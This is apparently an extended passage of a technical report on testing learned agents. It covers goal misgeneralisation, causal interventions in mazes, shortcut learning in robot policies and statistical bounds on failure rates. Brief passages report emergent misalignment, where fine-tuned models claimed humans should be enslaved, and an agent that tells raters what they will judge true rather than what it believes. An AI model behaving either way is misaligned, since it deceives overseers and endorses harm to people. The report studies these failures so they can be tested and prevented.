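Counting coins would have obscured this result, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

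Low reward also doesn't prove goal misgeneralisation, since an agent that has stopped working altogether scores badly too. The definition by Langosco and colleagues therefore compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of this path averaged over agents that pursue various possible goals, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over policies that pursue no goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

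p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, the researchers could calculate the probability that a policy was pursuing a goal. It was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old position and 0.0674 for one that got stuck. In larger tasks the calculation becomes intractable, so researchers have to judge by watching the agent.

Shah and colleagues found that the length of training episodes can also lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Their agent earned points for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem. In another test, the researchers gave the language model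 Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values to ask the user about. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?" before the answer.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation is possible but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Training on the levels where an agent does worst

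More varied training can prevent the fault. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced it. But this only works if someone already suspects that the coin's position is the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested training methods that search for the informative levels automatically (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025).

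Ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose that each level is worth at most one point and that the coin is away from the end in a fraction α of levels. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most α points on average. If α is 0.01, training that gets within 0.01 points of the best possible average may settle on this agent. The alternative is to use regret,

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

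where V(π; θ) is the reward that policy π can expect in level θ. Regret measures how much better the best policy would have done in the same level. For an agent that ignores the coin, it can be close to 1 wherever the coin has moved, however rare such levels are. The training program stores levels with high regret and gives the agent more practice on them. The researchers proved that if a policy comes within ε of minimising its worst regret, its reward will also be within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels.

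In their main experiment, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. Ordinary training produced mice that headed for the corner unless about 10 per cent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent, and some with less. The strongest method worked in all three of the researchers' tasks at every nonzero proportion they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

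However, that method used a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible score for each level, which would seldom be feasible outside a toy problem. The more realistic versions estimated the best possible score from the agent's best score so far. In a task with keys and chests, the agent rarely achieved a high score in the informative levels, so the estimates were poor and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs a simulator that can generate the informative levels and a reward that is correct in them. For example, training can't include a spill without a yellow sign if the warehouse simulator can't produce one.

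### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

The coin experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but a safety assessor would also like to predict which goal it will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from the agent's training history.

Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object in an eight-by-eight maze. The object was black, red or blue and had one of four shapes, so there were twelve possible goals. An agent earned one point for reaching its goal and lost a tenth of a point for each step that did not reach it. They trained one agent on each goal for three million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another three million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training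 and 96 with two, or 108 in total.

Each agent then faced mazes with two objects. The researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. Training had never required the agents to choose between such objects, so they could have chosen erratically.

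To check this, the researchers gave each object A a score V_A for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. The predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions identified the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of cases. This figure is an average over 298 agents, because the researchers had trained a further 190 with an irrelevant second object in the maze. It excludes pairs for which the agent had almost no preference. The agents' choices in new situations were therefore mostly consistent, even though nobody had specified them.

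Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But this doesn't hold for all agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, 89 per cent of the time. So a tester can't assume that the features that matter to one network will matter to another.

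Agents often kept their first-stage goals after the second stage. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned a reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned the new feature less strongly. This suggests that if the warehouse company's robot has learned to avoid yellow signs, trying to fix it by retraining on new spills that also have yellow signs may make it rely on the signs even more.

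### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model called latent policy gradients. The agents' networks have 4.8 million weights, but the model represents an agent with a list w of only ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. A list φ of ones and zeros describes an object, with a one for each feature it has. The agent's value for the object is

v = φ · Sw

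where the matrix S describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how far the agent confuses one feature with another. In a maze that contains only this object, the agent reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

The model assumes that training raises the goal's value until it reaches 1/τ, where a smaller τ means a more reliable agent. If training on a goal φ runs to completion with no other object present, it changes w to

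w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the amount by which the goal's current value falls short of its target. The formula makes up this shortfall with the smallest possible change to w, and stronger features take a larger share of the change. Geometrically, it projects w onto the set of points where the goal has the value 1/τ.

For example, suppose that S multiplies shapes by two, leaves colours unchanged and mixes no features. Let 1/τ be 5 and let w start at zero. An agent first trains on a red diamond. Sᵀφ is 1 for red and 2 for diamond, so its squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. The shortfall is also 5, so w increases by 1 for red and 2 for diamond. Applying S again gives the object's value, to which red contributes 1 and diamond contributes 4.

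The agent then trains on a red cross. Red already supplies 1, which leaves a shortfall of 4. Since 4/5 = 0.8, w increases by 0.8 for red and 1.6 for cross. The table shows the resulting values.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond | Red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

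The second stage raised the value of red, but left the cross with a lower value than it would have had without the first stage. It did not reduce the value of diamonds, because it included none. If the agent meets a red diamond and a red cross, the model predicts that it will go to the diamond about 69 per cent of the time, even though it was most recently trained only on red crosses. A test with only red crosses would not reveal this preference.

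In the real experiment, Brown and Young fitted 57 model parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Given only an agent's training history, the model identified the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear cases. Accuracy fell to 79.03 per cent when they disregarded the chance of the agent reaching neither object. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than a uniform guess. Its average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction, was 0.185, against 0.378 for the uniform guess. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model on the complete data, so either order matters little overall or the model doesn't capture its effect well.

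The experiment covers one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may fail for more complicated goals. For example, a warehouse robot should treat a person lying on the floor very differently from a standing person or a coat on the floor.

Each training history also used only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this. But without repeat runs using different seeds, nobody can tell how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much from chance in training.

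### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models also go through several stages of training, and a late stage can change behaviour on subjects unrelated to its training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for instance by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

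The experiment also compared models with different fine-tuning data. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, so training on code was not enough to cause it. It also did not appear when the data presented the insecure code as educational, so the vulnerabilities alone don't explain it. Plausibly, the models learned something about the apparent purpose of the code and applied it elsewhere. GPT-4o and the Qwen model are both about two years old, so current models may respond differently to the same data.

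The maze agents kept old goals through new training, while here a small amount of new training affected behaviour well beyond its subject. Either result could undermine a repair, so a developer who fine-tunes an agent to fix one fault has to repeat the earlier safety tests, including those that seem unrelated to the fault.

### From the training procedure to the installed copy

The number of copies limits what retraining can show about a procedure, because a fault can be absent from every copy by chance, just as it can be absent from every trial. If a procedure produces a certain fault in one copy in ten on average, ten copies will all be free of it about 35 per cent of the time.

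The same limit applies when a company compares two procedures. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation between seeds to the usual standard error of the difference between two medical imaging methods, A and B:

SE²_total = SE²_AB + δ²_A + δ²_B

A larger test set reduces SE_AB, the error from the choice of test images, but not δ_A or δ_B, the standard deviations between copies of each method. In simulations with δ_A and δ_B both set to one percentage point, a one-point advantage for either method was likely to be spurious whatever the size of the test set. The one-point standard deviation comes from studies with small datasets, so Sanchez and colleagues caution that they may have overestimated the problem for larger ones.

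Retraining is also expensive. Few developers could afford to train a large language model from scratch even five times, so they may repeat only the last stage. Doing so probably understates the variation between copies, since D'Amour and colleagues found that the first stage also affected how strongly their BERT copies relied on gender stereotypes.

Even retraining a robot many times leaves uncertainty about how the one that the company installs will behave. Suppose 3 out of 20 retrained robots drive through oil when there is no yellow sign. Before anyone tests the installed robot in this situation, 15 per cent is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that it will do the same. But its weights are already fixed, so the company can learn more by removing the sign and watching that robot. Disagreement between the retrained robots is useful mainly because it shows which situations to test.

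The company could also install whichever of the 20 agents did best in the stress tests. This is sensible, but that agent's score is probably due in part to luck in sampling, so it needs a fresh set of tests before it is used.

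## Experiments that change one thing in the agent's surroundings

The company has to test the warehouse robot with the oil or the yellow sign beside it, but not both, to find out which one it responds to. The results of further trials with both present would fit either explanation.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Causal analysis, a branch of statistics, distinguishes between observing a factor's value and setting it. Let R be the location of a reward and T the place where the agent ends up. P(T | R) is the probability of T among episodes in which R happened to take some value. P(T | do(R)), written with the "do-operator", is the probability of T when the tester sets R, overriding whatever normally determines it. The two probabilities can differ if the agent responds to something that varies along with R in ordinary episodes.

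*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) shows how large the difference can be. The researchers used a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of the left or right arm and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was grass and on the right if it was sand. (The paper's description of the set-up reverses this pairing, but its results fit only this one.) Agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and pill location. The researchers ran both agents in mazes with agent A's usual pairing, then moved the pill or changed the floor at random. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent went the stated way.

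| Situation | Agent's choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, usual floor | Left | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Pill on the right, usual floor | Right | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Tester puts pill on the left | Left | 53.6 | 99.6 |
| Tester puts pill on the right | Right | 47.3 | 99.6 |
| Tester lays grass | Left | 99.6 | 51.5 |
| Tester lays sand | Right | 98.7 | 49.7 |

In the usual mazes, both agents looked almost perfect. When the pill's location no longer depended on the floor, agent A found it only about half the time. It could still navigate, but it was using the floor to locate the pill.

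The arithmetic shows where the drop comes from. Let F be the type of floor. In ordinary episodes,

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

A pill on the left always comes with grass, so grass has a weight of 1 and sand a weight of 0. The sum is just agent A's success rate on grass, 0.996. When the tester sets R, the floor no longer depends on the pill, so each type of floor counts according to its overall frequency:

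P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

This is the adjustment formula. Déletang and colleagues do not report the separate terms, but a rough reconstruction is possible. If agent A ignores the pill, it goes left in 99.6 per cent of grass mazes and 1.3 per cent of sand mazes. If 53 per cent of the randomly chosen mazes had grass, then

0.996 × 0.53 + 0.013 × 0.47 ≈ 0.534

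which is close to the reported 0.536. Agent B succeeds 99.6 per cent of the time on either floor, so changing the weights makes no difference.

This is good evidence that agent B does not rely on the floor. The comparison involved only one agent of each type, so it provides little evidence about the role of luck in training.

### Moving the reward and pushing the agent

The same researchers tested generalisation in a square room. An agent trained with the reward only in the southern quadrant succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time on a test set with the same restriction. When they moved the reward between quadrants, the agent collected it in 98.6 per cent of episodes in the south, 71.1 per cent in the west, 50.7 per cent in the east and 23.0 per cent in the north. An agent trained with rewards all over the room scored at least 98.5 per cent in every quadrant.

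Averaging the first agent's four scores would give about 61 per cent, which hides how badly it does in the north. Déletang and colleagues therefore say an agent generalises robustly only if it can complete every task in the stated class. Since nobody can test every location, they divide the class into parts and estimate success in each. A tester can then divide the weak parts further to find where the failures begin.

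A third experiment tested memory. A grass or sand tile at the start of a wide corridor indicated whether the reward would be on the left or right at the far end. The agents could see only one tile around them. An agent with no internal memory still chose correctly 99.0 per cent of the time after a grass tile and 97.7 per cent after a sand tile, because it moved to the correct side of the corridor straight away and its position stored the answer. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, its success rate fell to 10.7 per cent after grass and 0.4 per cent after sand. An agent with internal memory crossed back after the push and succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time in both cases. A warehouse worker might push a robot in the same way, and the company would not discover the problem from undisturbed trials, however many it ran.

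Each of these experiments used 1,000 episodes in a small grid world. That is plenty to detect effects this large, but the researchers did not calculate confidence intervals, and they warn that their estimates could understate the probability of a failure.

Interventions can also expose habits that have no effect on success. In another grid world, the agent sometimes needed a key to open a door. Two agents both reached the reward in more than 97 per cent of episodes. When the door was already open, the agent that had trained only with closed doors still collected the key 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for the other. Unnecessary detours like this might cause harm in a busy aisle, even if they are harmless in an empty room.

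### Predicting a decision from past behaviour

Some situations are too dangerous to create on purpose, and after an accident there may be only one log to study. In either case, an assessor has to infer what the agent would have done from what it did elsewhere. Déletang and colleagues tried this with an agent that had taken a red pill from one of two rooms. They estimated a 99.2 per cent chance that it would also have taken the red pill in the other room. This estimate relied on their assumption that the agent was one of two known types, trained to collect either red pills or green ones.

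Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an assessor can infer under weaker assumptions. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chooses the action that this model predicts will work best. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the training environment. The assessor knows how often each action succeeded there but cannot see the model.

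In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical agent chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure is at level 1 in 40 per cent of the training patients and at level 0 in the rest. The agent then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues built two causal models that give exactly the same results for the training data but different results for these new patients. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom each treatment works.

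| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, either model | 40 | 60 |
| New patients, first model | 20 | 80 |
| New patients, second model | 80 | 40 |

An agent with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an agent with the second would choose treatment 0. The training record doesn't show which model the agent has.

The assessor can sometimes rule out an action, though. Let z be the new condition, here level 1, and let d and d′ be two actions. Training patients who were already at z show how well each action works at z. The data do not show how the others would have responded at z. In the worst case for d, it would have failed for all of them and d′ would have worked for all of them. If there is no other information about the patient, the assessor can be sure that the agent will prefer d to d′ only if

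P_d(z, success) − P_d′(z, success) > 1 − P_d′(z)

The left side is the observed advantage of d among patients at z, as a share of all patients. The right side is the share of patients who were not at z. In the example, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, but 0.6 of the patients were at the other level, so the assessor can't rule out treatment 0. If 90 per cent of training patients had been at level 1, an advantage of just over 0.1 would have been enough to rule it out. Prediction is therefore easier when the new condition was already common in training.

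The training record cannot rule out any action if the assessor knows that some factor will change but not how. Nor can it do so if the agent pursues a goal other than the one the assessor measured and the assessor knows nothing about how the two goals are related. An assessor who suspects goal misgeneralisation is in roughly the second position. However, records from several environments, including earlier experiments, can narrow the range of possible decisions.

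These are worst-case limits that count every model that fits the data as equally possible. Real training procedures favour some policies over others, which is why Brown and Young could use training histories to predict most of their maze agents' clear preferences. Such predictions can be useful, but they aren't guaranteed to be right. If the company can safely put its robot in front of oil with no sign, it should run that test.

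Asking the agent what it believes is not a reliable alternative either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that answers questions about the weather, some of which its developers cannot check. An honest agent reports what it believes, but another agent might give whatever answer the developers would rate as true. Both get perfect scores whenever the ratings are correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method using only feedback on behaviour can guarantee the honest agent, even if every rating during training is correct.

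### What robust success implies

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a very wide range of changes to its surroundings must have learned a causal model of those surroundings. Specifically, anyone who knows how the agent would decide after each change could use those decisions to reconstruct which factors affect which others, and how strongly.

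The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that a leaking valve may cause oil to spread across an aisle. A robot scores 1 for driving down a dry aisle, 0 for driving down an oily one and 0.5 for a detour, so it should take the detour if the chance of oil is above one half. It has to choose before it can see the floor. The tester tells it that with probability q the valve will be open, and otherwise the floor will be dry. Let p be the chance that an open valve leads to oil. The chance of oil is then qp, and the best choice changes when

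qp = 0.5

If the robot switches from driving straight ahead to taking the detour at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The tester has learned from the robot's choices alone that an open valve leads to oil 80 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure with the valve closed shows whether the valve makes any difference. Richens and Everitt extend this method to whole networks of causes. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstructed network is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when the shortfall is small.

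The theorem helps explain why robust generalisation should last. A robot that relied on yellow signs could not adapt to every combination of valves, signs and spills. But a tester can't conclude from a handful of successful interventions that an agent has an accurate causal model, because the theorem assumes the agent makes good decisions after every change in a very large set. It also assumes that the tester knows the agent's goal. An accurate causal model would help an agent pursue a harmful goal just as well as a good one.

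The proof is also restricted to tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the conditions that determine its score, which excludes most robots. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue goals over time, but finds that an agent can choose its next step optimally without having learned how its actions change the world.

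### Robots that follow the background

Recent experiments have found the grass-and-sand problem in much larger systems. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In a simulator, they told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, but all three went for a Coke can, which belongs to a task from a different part of the collection.

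In one experiment, researchers trained a real robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. When they swapped the cameras, the arm succeeded only 20 per cent of the time and often performed the task that had been paired with that camera position in training. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success with swapped cameras to 75 per cent and eliminated the wrong-task errors. More variety does not always help. In a simulator, giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint reduced success on new pairings of task and viewpoint to zero, because the viewpoint still revealed the task.

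In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to place a cup on the left or right according to a written instruction. In the demonstrations, a purple cup always went left and a green one right. In a second version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. The researchers then swapped these cues and recorded whether the robot followed the instruction and whether it attempted the task that matched the cue. The table gives percentages of trials, including those from a simulated experiment with a larger model, π₀, in which the cue was the camera's viewpoint.

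| Model | Cue | Success, usual pairing | Success, swapped | Followed the cue when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Cup colour | 95.0 | 77.5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | Cup colour | 95.0 | 57.5 | 17.5 |
| SmolVLA | Colour and towel | 100.0 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | Colour and towel | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| π₀ (simulated) | Viewpoint | 70 | 0 | 99 |

SmolVLA-V1's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and it followed the cue in every swapped trial. It learned from the same demonstrations as SmolVLA but uses an earlier vision-language model as its base. A developer therefore cannot judge the risk from the training data alone.

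The last column matters because an agent can fail for reasons other than following the cue. In the viewpoint experiment, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 62 to 10 per cent, but it never went for the object that matched the cue. A tester who recorded only success rates would have attributed its failures to the same fault as π₀'s.

Each real-robot result comes from one trained copy and twenty trials of each pairing. Forty swapped trials are enough to establish a fault that appears every time, but a fault that appears once in a hundred trials could easily go unseen.

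Gerigk and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call task scrubbing. An extra classifier is trained to predict the task from the model's visual features, while the visual part of the model is trained to make that prediction harder. This makes the image a less stable guide to the task, so the policy relies more on the instruction. In the real-robot test with colour and towel, task scrubbing raised SmolVLA-V1's success with swapped cues from 0 to 100 per cent. With the model π₀.₅ in the viewpoint experiment, it worked for two of the copies trained with different random seeds, but a third still followed the cue about 90 per cent of the time. A developer who had trained only one copy might have concluded either that the method works or that it fails, so each repaired copy needs its own test with swapped cues.

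### Interventions on language-model agents

A tester can also alter the reasoning that a language-model agent writes before it acts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted text favouring the agent's second-choice action. The insertion changed the agent's preference every time when the agent had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. The written reasoning therefore influences the choice, even late on. The experiment does not show which facts about the situation the agent responds to, because it changed only the reasoning.

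*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) proposes a test closer to the maze experiment, in which the agent's action should change when the decisive fact changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. The test needs both requirements because an agent that reacts to everything would meet the first, and one that ignores everything would meet the second. *PerturBot* (2026) applies a similar pair of requirements to robots.

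### Choosing what to change

The main weakness of all these experiments is that someone has to guess which factor matters. In the maze, the floor was an obvious candidate. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the factor will not be obvious in general, that finding the right experiment takes ingenuity and a lot of work, and that it's unclear how to automate this. Xing and colleagues could not identify which cues the policies trained on the large robot collection were using.

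One reply is that the tester can begin with the factor that *should* matter, which is usually known. Moving the pill exposed agent A's fault without anyone having to suspect the floor. The warehouse company can clean up the oil and change nothing else. If the robot still makes a detour, it is responding to something other than the oil, and the company can look for the cause. This simple test will miss a cue that disappears along with the oil, such as its reflection.

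Another approach is to remove each object from a scene in turn and measure how the agent's behaviour changes, so nobody has to guess which object matters. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) describes tests of this kind on a car in the driving simulator CARLA. However, removing one object at a time can miss cues that substitute for each other. If the robot avoids an aisle when it sees either a yellow sign or a traffic cone, and both are present, removing one changes nothing. Removing objects in pairs would solve this, but a scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs. The method also would not vary lighting, camera position or the agent's own location, because these are not objects.

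Other researchers let a model suggest the change. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) takes the object that a driving model names in its reasoning, removes it from the camera image and runs the model again. This can show that a stated reason has no effect on the driving, but it can't detect the effect of factors missing from the model's reasoning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a separate vision-language model looks at each scene and proposes an edit, such as adding a pedestrian or turning a green light red. It chooses from a fixed list of ten edits, so people have still decided in advance which factors can be tested.

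An agent tested on edited images may react to traces of the editing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares six driving policies on real camera frames from which the researchers removed pedestrians, and uses a detector to verify every edit. The detector can confirm that the pedestrian is gone, but a smudge left on the road could still affect the driving. A sensible control is to edit an empty patch of road of the same size and check that the car's plan stays the same. Simulators avoid smudges, but they can vary only what somebody has built into them. Automated searches can try far more combinations than a person could, but they have the same limit.

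## Counting failures in random trials

Suppose the warehouse robot passes its interventions. It goes round the oil with or without the sign, and drives normally when the floor is dry. The company now knows something about why the robot behaves as it does, but not how often it will fail in a normal week. To estimate that, the company can draw situations at random from a stated distribution, run one episode in each, and count the failures.

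Random trials are the standard way to reduce luck in sampling, and they let a tester calculate how much of that luck remains. They do little about coincidental cues or luck in training.

### A record without failures

The chance of N clean episodes, (1 − p)^N, falls as the failure probability p rises, so a clean record counts as evidence against a high p. Let δ be the risk that the company accepts of clearing an agent that is worse than it should be. The highest failure probability that still gives a clean record with probability δ satisfies

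(1 − p)^N = δ, and therefore p = 1 − δ^(1/N)

After N trials without a failure, a company can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is below 1 − δ^(1/N). At 95 per cent confidence, this bound is roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) gives the exact bound as 13.9 per cent after 20 such trials and 5.8 per cent after 50.

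Suppose the company wants to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that its robot fails in at most 5 per cent of episodes with a spill. If the robot completes N such episodes without failing, 0.95^N must be at most 0.1. N must therefore be at least ln 0.1 / ln 0.95 = 44.9, so 45 clean episodes are enough. A robot that fails exactly 5 per cent of the time would still pass this test in 9.9 per cent of attempts. The 90 per cent describes how reliable the test is, not the probability that a robot which has passed meets the 5 per cent limit. That probability also depends on what share of the robots tested exceed the limit.

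The same arithmetic gives a much less convenient answer for deaths on the road. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is 3/N, and

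N ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover this distance. (A later section covers how far driverless taxis have actually driven.) Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so showing parity on injuries takes only about 4 million miles. But a car that injures fewer people doesn't necessarily kill fewer, because the two kinds of crash can have different causes.

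### Allowing for some failures

If the robot fails in k of its N episodes, the company can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(N, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(N − j) = δ

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N episodes fail. With k = 0, the sum reduces to the formula for a clean record. The Clopper–Pearson bound holds at any sample size, while simpler methods assume the estimate follows a bell curve, which works badly when failures are very rare.

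Each failure the company allows makes the test longer. To support the same 5 per cent limit at 90 per cent confidence, it needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. It must choose a plan before it starts. If it runs 45 episodes, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 77, a robot that fails exactly 5 per cent of the time has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 9.9 to 14.5 per cent. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, points out that testers who want to stop early can use intervals designed for that purpose.

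### Telling two policies apart

The company may also want to know whether a retrained robot is better than the old one. This usually takes more trials than people expect. Gao and colleagues warn that a difference between 60 and 70 per cent success over 20 trials may be noise. If those are the true rates, the worse policy will still do at least as well as the better one in about three out of ten such comparisons.

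A tester who plans a comparison has to limit two kinds of error. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and is usually 5 per cent. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and is usually 80 per cent. For success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of trials needed for each policy is

N = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

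where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to these two error rates. For 60 and 70 per cent, this gives (1.322 + 0.563)² / 0.01, or about 356 trials of each policy.

Starting both policies from the same situations can reduce the number of runs needed. Only situations in which one policy succeeds and the other fails help to separate them, so the reduction depends on how often the policies disagree. If they disagree in 30 per cent of situations, the formula that Abuelsamen recommends requires about 233 matched pairs, which is still about 466 runs.

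Published experiments are usually far smaller. Of the 113 papers on robot hands that Abuelsamen surveyed, 89 reported tests on real robots, and 19 of those didn't state the number of trials. When papers gave the number of trials per condition, it was most often ten. Even if all ten trials succeed, the failure probability could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compares robot policies trained from scratch on one task with policies first trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations and then fine-tuned. The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones, generally 50 real or 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and condition.

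In the real trials, the operator did not know which policy was controlling the robot. The team tested all the policies in random order from one starting arrangement before moving to the next, so that a change in the light would not favour any one policy. To reset the scene, the operator matched the camera's view to a transparent image of the desired arrangement. Other staff rechecked about 27 per cent of the recorded trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 per cent of those.

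With the larger samples, the team could see where the broad training helped. On 16 simulated tasks from that training, the fine-tuned policies were clearly better on only 3 under normal conditions, but on 10 when the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. The team deliberately made tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time, so the success rates are not estimates of how well the robots would do at work.

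The team concluded that there is a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". They acknowledge that their own analysis covers the randomness of the trials but not the variation between copies trained from different random seeds.

### CORE-RL

A company that buys a robot controller may be unable to inspect its weights or training data. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for this situation that needs only the controller's responses to observations.

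An episode counts as a failure if the agent doesn't achieve the task, its total safety cost exceeds a budget, or both. Separate scores would be easier to exploit, because an agent could avoid breaking any safety rule by ending every episode immediately, or might complete every task by ignoring the rules. The test accepts an agent only if the Clopper–Pearson bound on this combined failure probability is at most 5 per cent.

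The researchers tried the test on three simulated robots: a four-legged one with a speed limit, and a car and a simpler "point" robot that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They trained each with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and with "Lagrangian" versions of both, which adjust the penalty for unsafe behaviour during training. They ran 10,000 episodes with each of the twelve policies. The table gives the percentage of episodes that failed and the upper bound on the combined rate.

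| Robot | Algorithm | Task failed | Safety budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | PPO | 15.6 | 97.5 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Four-legged | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| Four-legged | TRPO | 1.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Four-legged | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Car | PPO | 0.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.4 |
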